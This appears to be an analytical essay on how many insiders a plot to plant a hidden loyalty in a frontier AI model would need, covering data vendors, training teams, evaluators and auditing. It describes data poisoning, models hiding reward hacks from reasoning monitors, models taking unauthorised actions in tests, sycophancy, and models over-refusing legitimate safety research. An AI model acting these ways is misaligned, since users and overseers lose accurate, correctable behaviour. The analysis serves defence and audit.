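Using agents instead of human helpers removes witnesses, but it can create a record. Two colleagues can plan something on a walk, while someone directing an agent normally has to type the instructions into a system the company runs. Banerjee gives this as one reason hidden loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. The instructions have to be close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, and Banerjee thinks the person probably can't disguise them easily. A developer could therefore concentrate on monitoring the people who give instructions, which should remain practical even when the agents' work becomes too advanced for humans to follow.

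This helps only if the company keeps the conversations and somebody examines them. Kastner's chief executive escapes detection because his model doesn't log what he tells it. Even where logs exist, people may read very few of them, as with the flagged agent transcripts at Anthropic. An auditor should ask whether anyone at the company, however senior, can use a capable model without leaving a record, and who can delete records.

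An agent might also refuse to help, or report the request. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn set, although it was a legitimate research problem. Those refusals are weak evidence of how either model would respond to a request to plant a hidden loyalty, and a developer loses this protection wherever it lets staff use a helpful-only model. Kastner suggests requiring all sufficiently powerful models, including those a company uses internally, to follow the model specification. That would rule out the helpful-only model on which the fictional plot depends, but evaluators sometimes need such a model to test what a system can do when it doesn't refuse. For those cases, it would be more realistic to limit who may use the model and log every session.

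Davidson wants AI systems to follow the law and not be loyal to one individual. Filan worried that this could make states too rigid, since some good political changes began with illegal acts, and Davidson agreed that a naive version might lock in too much. The objection has little force inside an AI company, because an agent can refuse to make an undisclosed change to its employer's training data without settling any constitutional question.

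Models from other companies could provide a further check. Davidson suggests that two laboratories could train their systems separately and have each audit the other's for hidden loyalties. A customer could divide control between the systems, for example by having one company's system operate a military robot and giving the other's the power to shut the robot down. Banerjee also favours cross-checking, because a principal who has infiltrated one laboratory probably hasn't infiltrated them all. One insider could still plant the loyalty, but the plotter might need a second at the other company to harm a customer who relied on both systems in this way. The smallest conspiracy could therefore rise from one insider to two.

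Cross-checking works best when the models are about equally capable. In Kastner's scenario, rivals insist on an audit, but by then the leading company's AI is so far ahead that it can defeat their tests. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull ahead, and so doesn't regard cross-checking as a complete answer.

A lone plotter would also have to trust the agents. Filan argued that a company able to make an AI system secretly loyal to itself should worry that the system secretly has other goals, in which case seizing power with its help would hand that power to the AI. Davidson disagreed, saying that the company might have strong evidence that its system was safe, and that if it was willing to deploy the system anyway, adding a loyalty might not make matters much worse. He agreed that a coup would probably mean spreading the AI more widely and quickly than the company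 otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment might deter some plotters.

Kastner also says that, from the outside, a chief executive using a loyal AI looks the same as an AI using a chief executive. The executive might need to be unreasonably confident to go ahead. A human accomplice with the right skills could at least inspect some of the agents' work, so a cautious plotter has a reason to recruit one even if the agents could do everything themselves.

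## Whether data vendors and annotators would have to take part

Both of these views mostly concern a developer's own employees. But many, perhaps most, of the people who shape a frontier model after pretraining work for data vendors, which sell training data to AI developers and hire contractors to produce it. If a hidden loyalty needed these contractors' cooperation, nobody could keep it secret for long, because there are tens of thousands of them. If it didn't need their cooperation, their numbers would offer little protection, though one of them might notice something. An outsider might also use a vendor to tamper with the model.

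### What vendors sell

The simplest product that data vendors sell is an example answer. A contractor writes a question a user might ask and the ideal reply, and the developer uses the pair in supervised fine-tuning. Contractors also rank the model's replies for preference training, and write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. A lawyer's rubric for a legal brief might require the right precedent and the correct filing deadline. A grader can then apply it to thousands of attempts without further help from the lawyer. Vendors also build environments for reinforcement learning, such as simulated software in which an AI agent can practise a job.

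Rubrics and environments became important because training on people's rankings had limits. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a growing worry in the industry that progress would stall. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. Software was an exception because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers have paid professionals billions of dollars to write tests for this kind of work.

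Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, has also moved into environments. In July it bought the start-up Deeptune (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). According to Mercor's chief executive, Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*).

### From 40 contractors to tens of thousands

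In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, and an investigator could have interviewed all of them in a couple of weeks. Interviewing every contractor is no longer realistic. Mercor alone hired 30,000 in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Some work 10 hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months.

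Vendors give larger figures, but these are less useful because they cover every client at once and don't show how many people worked on any particular model. Foody counts more than five million experts in Mercor's network, whereas 凤凰网 gives the company's own estimate that about 30,000 work on its platform in a given week. The larger number presumably includes many people who signed up and do little or nothing. Scale AI, a rival, claims more than 700,000 graduates.

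The leading AI developers are among the main buyers of data vendors' work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays financial details about the vendor Mercor that The Information, a technology news site, obtained in July. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and its main clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

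AI has taken over some of the rating. In Anthropic's first work on constitutional AI, also from 2022, a model used a short list of written principles to judge which of two replies was less harmful, although people still rated helpfulness. Developers now use models to write training data too. Banerjee and Aarne say that companies increasingly train on such synthetic data, but they don't say how much, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure. Mercor's growth suggests that AI feedback hasn't made people redundant so far. More of their work now goes into writing criteria for models to apply.

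### How a batch reaches the model

The Chinese feature follows a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who lost her content-marketing work to AI and then took a job training it through Mercor. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers called the customer only "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for.

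Developers publish little about what happens after delivery, so the later steps in this table rest mostly on inference.

| Step | Who does it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Commission the work and set guidelines | Developer's staff and vendor's managers | Inferred |
| Write questions, answers and criteria | Contractors | Documented at Mercor |
| Review the contractors' work | Workers further down the line | Documented at Mercor, but not who employs them |
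| Filter the delivered batch | Developer's staff, with automated filters | Inferred |
| Decide whether to use it, and how much | Post-training team | Inferred; permissions unknown |

Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet post-training data less rigorously than pretraining data, because companies know that attackers plant text on the public internet but may underestimate the risk from insiders. They want developers to give data from outside suppliers extra scrutiny. They also say that vendors still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with a batch of data, and suggest research into records of who handled it.

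### Could a plotter do without the annotators?

Contractors would not have to know about a hidden loyalty. Each contractor sees a small part of the data, reviewers may reject what they write, and training combines their work with everyone else's. On a project with 300 equally productive contractors, one dishonest contractor would supply a third of one percent of the data. An insider at the developer who was planting a loyalty would also have little reason to recruit contractors, because anyone with permission to change the final data mix could add material that didn't come from a vendor.

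In October 2025 Banerjee judged it improbable that a plotter could instil a hidden loyalty by corrupting human feedback. Supplying the feedback personally or with a few trusted allies would take too much labour. As a rough indication of the amount, Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, or roughly $400 million for the first half of 2026. The plotter could instead corrupt the existing raters, but Banerjee thought their anonymity would make them hard to reach and that any attempt would probably leave a paper trail.

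The point about anonymity is the most out of date. Banerjee had in mind crowd workers like those who do small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whereas Mercor interviews its applicants on camera and knows who they are. Contractors have also accused Mercor of failing to protect their details, and Bindley (2026), in *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*, counted at least seven class-action lawsuits against the company within a few weeks of a data breach. If criminals have a list of people who rate frontier models, a foreign intelligence service could presumably get one too.

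The labour argument is sound for a broad loyalty but weaker for a narrow one, because a large workforce gives the least protection on subjects that few of its members know. A project with 300 contractors may have only three tax lawyers. Rubrics make this worse. When hundreds of people rank answers, one person's odd preferences mostly average out, but a single lawyer's rubric may score thousands of attempts, and unless a second lawyer checks it, nothing offsets the first lawyer's preferences. Because a rubric may have had only one independent reviewer or none, a developer that relies on the size of its vendor's workforce should find out how many people independently reviewed each one.

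A developer that replaces contractors with models, whether to judge outputs or to write training data, loses people who might have objected to a hidden loyalty. Banerjee rated AI feedback a highly plausible route to one, the opposite of the verdict on human feedback. When a model does the judging, there are no raters to bribe, and influence passes to whoever can edit the model specification or choose the judge. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to its successors through the synthetic data it writes, and they recommend recording which model produced each sample.

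### A way in for outsiders

Vendors could still do harm even though an insider could bypass them. Unlike contractors, the vendor's own staff who assemble a delivery can presumably change the whole batch after the reviewers have finished with it, so the size of the workforce doesn't protect against them.

In April 2026, the data vendor Mercor confirmed that outsiders had breached its systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect applications to AI services. The code was meant to collect login credentials and spread widely, and was removed within hours of its discovery. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including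 source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the stolen material included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects.

Nolan reports that data was stolen, not that it was altered, and theft alone can't make a model disloyal. But someone with a valid login may be able to change files as well as copy them. In that case, an attacker could alter the training data without involving any of the vendor's staff or contractors.

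Meta suspended its work with Mercor over the incident and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. But in November, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach. This is a reason not to count on the market to punish lax security at vendors.

A vendor is an attractive target partly because it serves so many developers. Mercor already works for several competing American laboratories and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Even an accidental fault at one supplier can affect many developers. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, describes how AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests by Irregular, which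 evaluates models' cybersecurity skills. Irregular attributed all three incidents to the same problem with its test environment. Irregular isn't a data vendor and there is no suggestion that the problem was deliberate, but developers also buy training environments from outside suppliers. If three leading companies failed to catch an accidental flaw, they might also miss one that was deliberately hidden.

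Developers take the risk of leaks through suppliers seriously. Google planned to stop using Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, because rival laboratories feared that their secrets would leak, according to a Reuters report cited in the blog post *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. A vendor partly owned by a rival should raise just as much concern about the data it supplies.

Foody describes Mercor as using the same network of experts to train and evaluate frontier models. If a developer buys both its training tasks and its tests from one supplier, the same people may decide what the model learns and how to test it. Using different suppliers for the two would be a simple precaution.

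Even so, a plotter at a vendor would know little about what happened to the data after delivery. Banerjee and Aarne describe tampering with public pretraining data as "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control what survives filtering or how it affects the model. A vendor employee is better placed, since the developer has ordered the data and intends to use it, but would normally have no view of the developer's filters, the other data in the mix or later training. The plotter might never learn whether the attempt had worked, which is a serious drawback for anyone planning to rely on a loyal model.

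### The 250-document study

A very small share of the training data can change how a model behaves. In a 2025 study, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to the pretraining data to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked reliably at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

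Earlier researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data. If the absolute number matters instead, a developer can't make a bad batch safe by adding more good data, and one argument for ignoring annotators looks weaker. A vendor's delivery could easily contain more than 250 items. The paper also reports similar weaknesses in fine-tuning, which is closer to how vendors' data is used.

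The result is much weaker evidence about hidden loyalties. Producing gibberish on cue requires no understanding of anyone's interests, and the researchers could measure it in a base model, before any post-training. A loyalty would have to survive post-training and still benefit its principal. Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence when they read the study as a sign that a small number of samples can poison models of any size.

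The study also doesn't show how many conspirators would be needed. One person can write 250 documents, and according to Anthropic, an attacker's main obstacle is getting documents into the training data rather than the number needed. The experiment didn't test how many people that takes, which depends on who has access, because the researchers controlled the training data.

### What contractors could notice

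A hidden loyalty would not have to involve data vendors or annotators. Someone at the developer with permission to change the training data could act without them, and an update after release might use no new vendor data. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* calls data-labelling companies important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have sometimes cut their spending. This may understate how much developers rely on them, since a company that stopped buying expert data might struggle to keep up with its rivals. But even if every frontier model contains contractors' honest work, the contractors would not have to join the conspiracy for that work to be used.

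Annotators could still see evidence of a hidden loyalty. Those who write answers or rubrics see the guidelines, and might object to a guideline to favour a particular company or politician. Those who rate conversations see what a model produces. For her second Mercor project, Katya assessed a chatbot's conversations with what appeared to be real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. A rater in her position could notice if the chatbot kept recommending the same language school.

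The rater might not report it. Contractors who don't know who the client is can't easily tell a hidden loyalty from the client's open policy of promoting its own products. They may have nobody to tell except a manager at the vendor, and most of the workers in 凤凰网's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. They also may not stay long enough to learn what is normal. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined. And no contractor sees what the developer adds or removes after delivery, which is when an insider would be most likely to act.

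A developer could learn more from contractors by letting them report oddities directly to its own security staff instead of through the vendor. It should also keep a copy of every batch the vendor delivers, in records that nobody can alter undetected, so that an auditor can compare the delivery with the data used in training. If suspicious material is in the delivery, the investigation starts at the vendor. If it appears only in the training data, the auditor can focus on the few people who could have changed the data after delivery, rather than on thousands of contractors.

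## Whether the teams that train the model could be left out

A plotter would find it much harder to do without the developer's own training teams than without contractors. The few people who could change training data after a vendor delivers it mostly belong to those teams. A hidden loyalty is also stored in a model's weights, which change only when somebody trains the model. Evaluators might miss a loyalty and release staff might ship one, but neither would create it in their ordinary work. The training teams are therefore the staff most likely to be necessary, though a plotter might be able to get the model trained without them.

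### Five jobs within post-training

Training a frontier model involves at least five functions, though one engineer may perform several of them. Developers publish very little about who must approve a change, so most of the third column is inference.

| Function | What it controls | Who normally reviews a change | Who else would see the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the model specification | The behaviour that training aims for | Senior staff and colleagues from other teams (inferred) | Anyone who reads the document |
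| Choosing the fine-tuning mix | Which examples the model imitates, and in what proportions | Staff who run filters and spot checks (documented at Anthropic) | Evaluators and staff who use the model |
| Building reward models and graders | Which outputs score well | Fellow engineers, through code review (inferred) | People who read training transcripts |
| Building reinforcement learning environments | Which tasks the model practises | Staff who look for faulty tasks before training (documented at Anthropic) | People who read training transcripts, and evaluators |
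| Running the final training job | Which data, graders and settings produce the released weights | Leads of the run (inferred; permissions unknown) | Evaluators and, later, every user |

The specification has the widest reach because the other functions build on it. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate and grade training data, so one altered sentence could influence thousands of examples without anyone editing a dataset. But a loyalty written into the specification would be hard to hide, since colleagues across the company can presumably read it. A plotter could leave the specification unchanged and so would not need to involve its writers.

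The fine-tuning mix can go wrong even when every dataset in it is sound. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's April assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives an example. The company's models had been refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance between datasets meant to teach safe behaviour in agents, which had led the models to refuse prompts written in certain styles. Reading the examples one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

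Some influences on a training mix are old. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. An auditor who asks only about this year's changes would miss choices made several models ago.

Anthropic automatically filters much of its training data, but not all of it, and staff regularly spot-check the data by hand. The company expects to catch most attempts to add egregiously harmful material, as well as large amounts of suspicious material. But it rates these reviews as a weak safeguard against a model trying to corrupt its successor's training data. The assessment doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people. An employee may have permissions that Mythos Preview lacked, such as managing access controls, so the reviews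 are unlikely to be any stronger against an insider.

Graders need a different review, because a fault in one affects every output it scores. In April 2025, for example, a change in the reward signals helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Anthropic monitors the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, and it tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The monitor flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to treat them as severe. It didn't reliably catch one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

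We can learn little about favouritism from those results. A model that learned a preference from a biased grader would be doing what the grader rewarded, so it would not be cheating. Someone has to review the grader itself. Anthropic notes that security-relevant code gets much more consistent review than code for early-stage research, but an outsider can't tell which standard applies to a grader. An auditor should ask which one does, and should want it to be the stricter one.

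Anthropic documents the most checking for training environments. Before training Mythos Preview, staff looked for tasks that a model could cheat on and for instructions that didn't match what the task rewarded. They found and fixed many faults and know that some got through, but they haven't measured how many they miss. They also looked for environments that might encourage a model to seek power, asking whether the task rewarded goals well beyond its own scope and whether gaining resources or influence would help. None scored highly, and a manual review of the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. These two questions are sensible checks for accidental misalignment, but a task that taught a model to favour one supplier could pass both.

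A few training environments can substantially change a model's behavior. Anthropic researchers trained a version of the company's Opus model on 80 environments that they knew rewarded cheating, and the model began to cheat readily when it believed its work was being scored. The company's automated alignment audit missed the change.

Noticing a trait does not always lead to a remedy either. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two traits of the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both traits in earlier system cards, so its staff knew about them,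 but it still released the models to customers.

Someone starts the final training job with a particular set of data, graders and settings, and others keep it running. OpenAI credited only 12 people with GPT-4's flagship training runs, so this group may be small. Its members work closest to the released weights, but they could easily contribute to a hidden loyalty without knowing it. Later training by other teams may erode an earlier change, so the last stage matters most.

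Companies can stop training when they are worried enough. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies temporarily halted some reinforcement learning after agents in test environments acted on the internet without authorisation. People had noticed what those agents did, but a hidden loyalty that worked as intended would go unnoticed, so nobody would have a reason to call for a pause.

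### A necessary function without a necessary team

Every route to a hidden loyalty in a model's weights includes some training, so training is the only function considered so far that has proved necessary. But training is necessary almost by definition, and a developer can't do much with this result until it knows who can train the model.

The most obvious route is for a member of the official training team to make the change, which makes at least one member a knowing participant. If someone else tampers with material the team relies on, the team is still involved, but nobody on it has to know. The outsider who planted a behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 through public data needed DeepSeek's engineers to train the model, which they did in good faith. If these were the only routes, the team would be necessary, but no member would have to join the conspiracy.

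The team isn't necessary if someone outside it can also train the model. That person might be an infrastructure administrator, a researcher in another department, or an executive who directs AI agents. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional attack in which Chinese intelligence officers break into the accounts of several pretraining engineers without recruiting any of them. The distinction between using an engineer's account and recruiting the engineer also applies in post-training, because a computer system checks an account's permissions and can't detect whether its owner is the one using it.

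There is also some evidence that people outside production teams train frontier models. Anthropic tested a variant of Mythos Preview trained to refuse fewer harmful requests, and its researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models to study them. This is useful safety work, but it means that the ability to retrain a capable model probably extends beyond the staff who produce the released version. It is unknown whether the researchers who make such variants could also deploy one. If they could, or if anyone could substitute a different model for the approved one, a plotter might bypass the production team.

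A product can also change without any training. Companies put standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of each conversation, and whoever edits them can alter what the model does. A loyalty written there would not be in the weights, so it would disappear when someone replaced the text. Any colleague with permission to read the prompt could find it. An auditor should still check who can edit the prompt, because customers can be cheated through the prompt as well as through the weights.

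The official training team could be left out at any company where someone outside the team can both train a copy of the model and get that copy deployed. At a company that prevents this, any way of installing a hidden loyalty would involve the official team, although its members may all be innocent. Outsiders don't know which is true of any leading developer. To find out, a developer would have to look beyond job titles and list every account that can write to the weights of a release candidate (a version it is considering for release), including those of administrators and automated systems, and compare the list with the training team's membership.

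The number of team members a plotter would need depends partly on how ambitious the loyalty is. Anthropic has found that small modifications to its production training don't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment, which suggests that a broad loyalty would take more than one edit, and perhaps changes to several of the five functions. This evidence is limited because the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and nobody was trying to create a hidden loyalty. Even if several functions had to change, one person might be able to change them all. But in a company that gives each function to a different group and enforces the division, the same plan would need several people or several stolen accounts.

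Anthropic says that deliberate corruption of training data could substantially change a model's alignment, and that its safeguards can't definitively rule this out. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". Both conditions matter because training engineers are authorised to modify the model, so a system that blocks only unauthorised changes would let their secret ones through.

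### How a penalty reached Gemini's reasoning

Training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody on the team intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In this run, the model could lower its penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

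The model mostly learned to mention hacking less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that it used 61% fewer terms related to hacking by the end of training, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair measure of how often it hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

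Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop, since they might otherwise have stopped for some unrelated reason. Google was analysing a small existing run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger runs.

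The case is awkward for anyone who relies on people to review training. A colleague who searched the transcripts for admissions of cheating would have found that they fell by more than half, and might have taken this as an improvement. The specification and the training data could both have been good, because the fault was in what information the scoring process had access to. To catch it, a reviewer had to know how the parts of the system were connected, or compare what the model wrote with what it did.

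The same sort of mistake has affected models that customers used. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to written reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths environments. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the finished models' reasoning, but thinks it may have had some effect on their ability to keep secrets.

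Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic's processes but credits the company with reporting the problem openly, which made outside criticism possible. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) The criticism seems fair, because Anthropic had a policy against this kind of training and nobody was trying to hide the error, yet it still reached three models. An insider who made a change of similar size could also explain it away.

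Neither company's error was a planted loyalty. No person or organisation stood to gain from a model that cheated quietly, and there is no sign that anyone meant it to happen. The errors matter for the number of conspirators because they show that a few engineers can change a model's character without most of their colleagues noticing. To tell such an accident from a plot, an investigator would need a record of who changed the scoring code, when, and for what stated reason, because this information can't be recovered from the finished model.

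A team may also learn about a trait long after the people who could explain it have moved on. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what appears in its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions

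In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model made by Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. If someone asked for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, for example, it might search for Musk's posts. This resembles a hidden loyalty much more closely than the Gemini case does, because the behavior had an identifiable beneficiary and xAI had not told users to expect it.

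xAI said the behaviour was unintended. According to the company, when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But it knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's position. xAI responded by changing the system prompt to tell the model to rely on its own analysis.

If this explanation is right, Grok 4 did not have a planted loyalty, because nobody had set out to make it defer to Musk. The explanation fits what users saw, but only someone with access to xAI's training records could confirm it. An auditor at another company should want the same kind of records, because an executive who had planted a preference for the company's owner could also claim that the model worked it out for itself.

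Reviewing each proposed change to training might not have prevented this. If xAI is right, nobody had written an instruction for Grok to consult Musk, so a careful colleague would have had nothing to object to. The behaviour arose from ordinary facts about the model, such as its knowledge of who made it and its ability to search. To find it, someone had to ask the finished model about subjects on which Musk has strong views and see what it did. Either nobody at xAI did this before release, or whoever did failed to get the behaviour fixed.

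Users caught Grok consulting Musk's opinions because they could see its searches. If the model had absorbed those opinions in training and repeated them without a search, users would have seen only its answers and might have attributed any slant to chance, so a developer can't count on its users to catch the next case.

### Published specifications as a check

The specification, which states how the developer intends the model to behave, is the only product of the training teams that outsiders can readily read, so it is a useful check on those teams. If the model favours its owner and the published specification doesn't mention that preference, something has gone wrong, whether or not anyone intended it.

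Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024 and has revised it several times.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Names its main authors. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts | Appears in the company's name |
| Publication | Public and free to reuse. Anthropic also gives its models more specific guidelines | Public and free to reuse, with dated earlier versions. The public text may omit some details |
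| Internal models | Covers mainline, general-access Claude models. Some specialised models don't fully fit it | Covers the models behind OpenAI's products. It doesn't clearly extend to models that only staff use |

Naming the authors makes it easier to ask someone why a passage is there, but it doesn't show who else can edit the text. OpenAI's dated versions are more useful for tracing a change, because an outsider can compare them and see when a sentence appeared. Ideally a developer would publish both the names and the dated versions.

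The contents of the companies' published guidelines also make it riskier for an executive to recruit openly among the training staff. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec tells OpenAI's models not to pursue revenue for the company as a goal in its own right. An engineer whose boss asks for a model that quietly favours the company can point to these passages and say that the request contradicts what the company has told the public. The passages have no effect on a plotter who asks nobody for help, or who gives colleagues an innocent explanation.

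Both companies also rely on some unpublished detail. They have good reasons to withhold it, since publishing complete instructions on dangerous subjects could help people get around them. Anthropic says its guidelines should be consistent with the constitution, which takes priority in a conflict, but only someone who can read the guidelines can check whether they are. A developer could let outside auditors read its guidelines in confidence, and let most of its own staff read them but only a few edit them.

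The gap for internal models is more serious, because an insider might have more use for a loyal model inside the company, where it could help train its successors. Anthropic seems to apply the constitution more broadly than its formal scope. It used the constitution as a standard when it assessed the risks of Mythos Preview, which only a limited group of customers could use at the time, but which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily for coding and generating data. However, the variant trained to refuse fewer harmful requests departed from the constitution on purpose. A specification can't serve as a check on a model that isn't supposed to follow it, so developers need a separate written statement of what each such variant is for and who may use it.

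Publishing a specification doesn't prove that the training team used it. A developer could record which versions of the specification and of any unpublished guidelines each training run used, including runs for internal models. If the record for a released model listed a version that the company had never published, an auditor would know which document to request and could use its edit history to decide whom to interview first.

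## Whether evaluators and red teams must be complicit or only miss it

Training records mostly help someone who already suspects a model. Before a release, the evaluators and red teams who test the model are best placed to form that suspicion. Davidson's ideal coalition for a plot would include some of them, but a plotter needs their help only if honest evaluators would probably find the loyalty and could then stop the release, even if someone more senior wanted to go ahead.

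### What each kind of testing can find

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists the outside assessments it coordinated for GPT-5, which covered long unsupervised tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning, and offensive hacking. A model with a hidden loyalty could score much the same on most of these as a model without one. A developer would still learn from the scores how much damage a disloyal model could do.

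Safety red-teamers try to make a model do something harmful, often by playing a malicious user. In its May 2025 post-mortem on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by such users, and that it used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches. A hidden loyalty harms the user, so a red-teamer could spend weeks asking for help with weapons without asking a question that might reveal it, such as which of two suppliers to hire.

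Informal expert testing has no fixed script. In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers who know its model specification well talk to each new model to get a feel for its behavior. Testers can notice problems nobody thought to write a test for, but they would find a narrow loyalty only if the conversation happened to reach the right subject.

Only an alignment audit is designed to find hidden goals. Auditors can question the model, examine its internals or search its training data, each of which requires different access. The third column below is inferred from what each test examines.

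| Kind of testing | What the tester does | Could it reveal a hidden loyalty? | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores the model on set tasks | Rarely | Prompts and answers |
| Safety red teaming | Tries to make the model cause harm | Only if testers also play the victim | Prompts and answers |
| Informal expert testing | Talks to the model and judges its behaviour | A broad one, perhaps; a narrow one by luck | Prompts and answers |
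| Alignment audit | Looks for hidden or unintended goals | Yes, but not reliably | Prompts and answers at least, preferably also weights, earlier checkpoints and training data |

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The post-mortem describes in unusual detail how a flawed model got past its evaluators. The update combined several candidate improvements, including changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

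The new signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

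OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec explicitly discourages it, but no test in the release process measured it. Some researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process either.

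Some of the expert testers did say the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose good numbers over a few people's subjective impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

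OpenAI promised several changes to its review process:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unreliability as reasons to block one, even when the only evidence was qualitative.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before other users.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
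- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be small.

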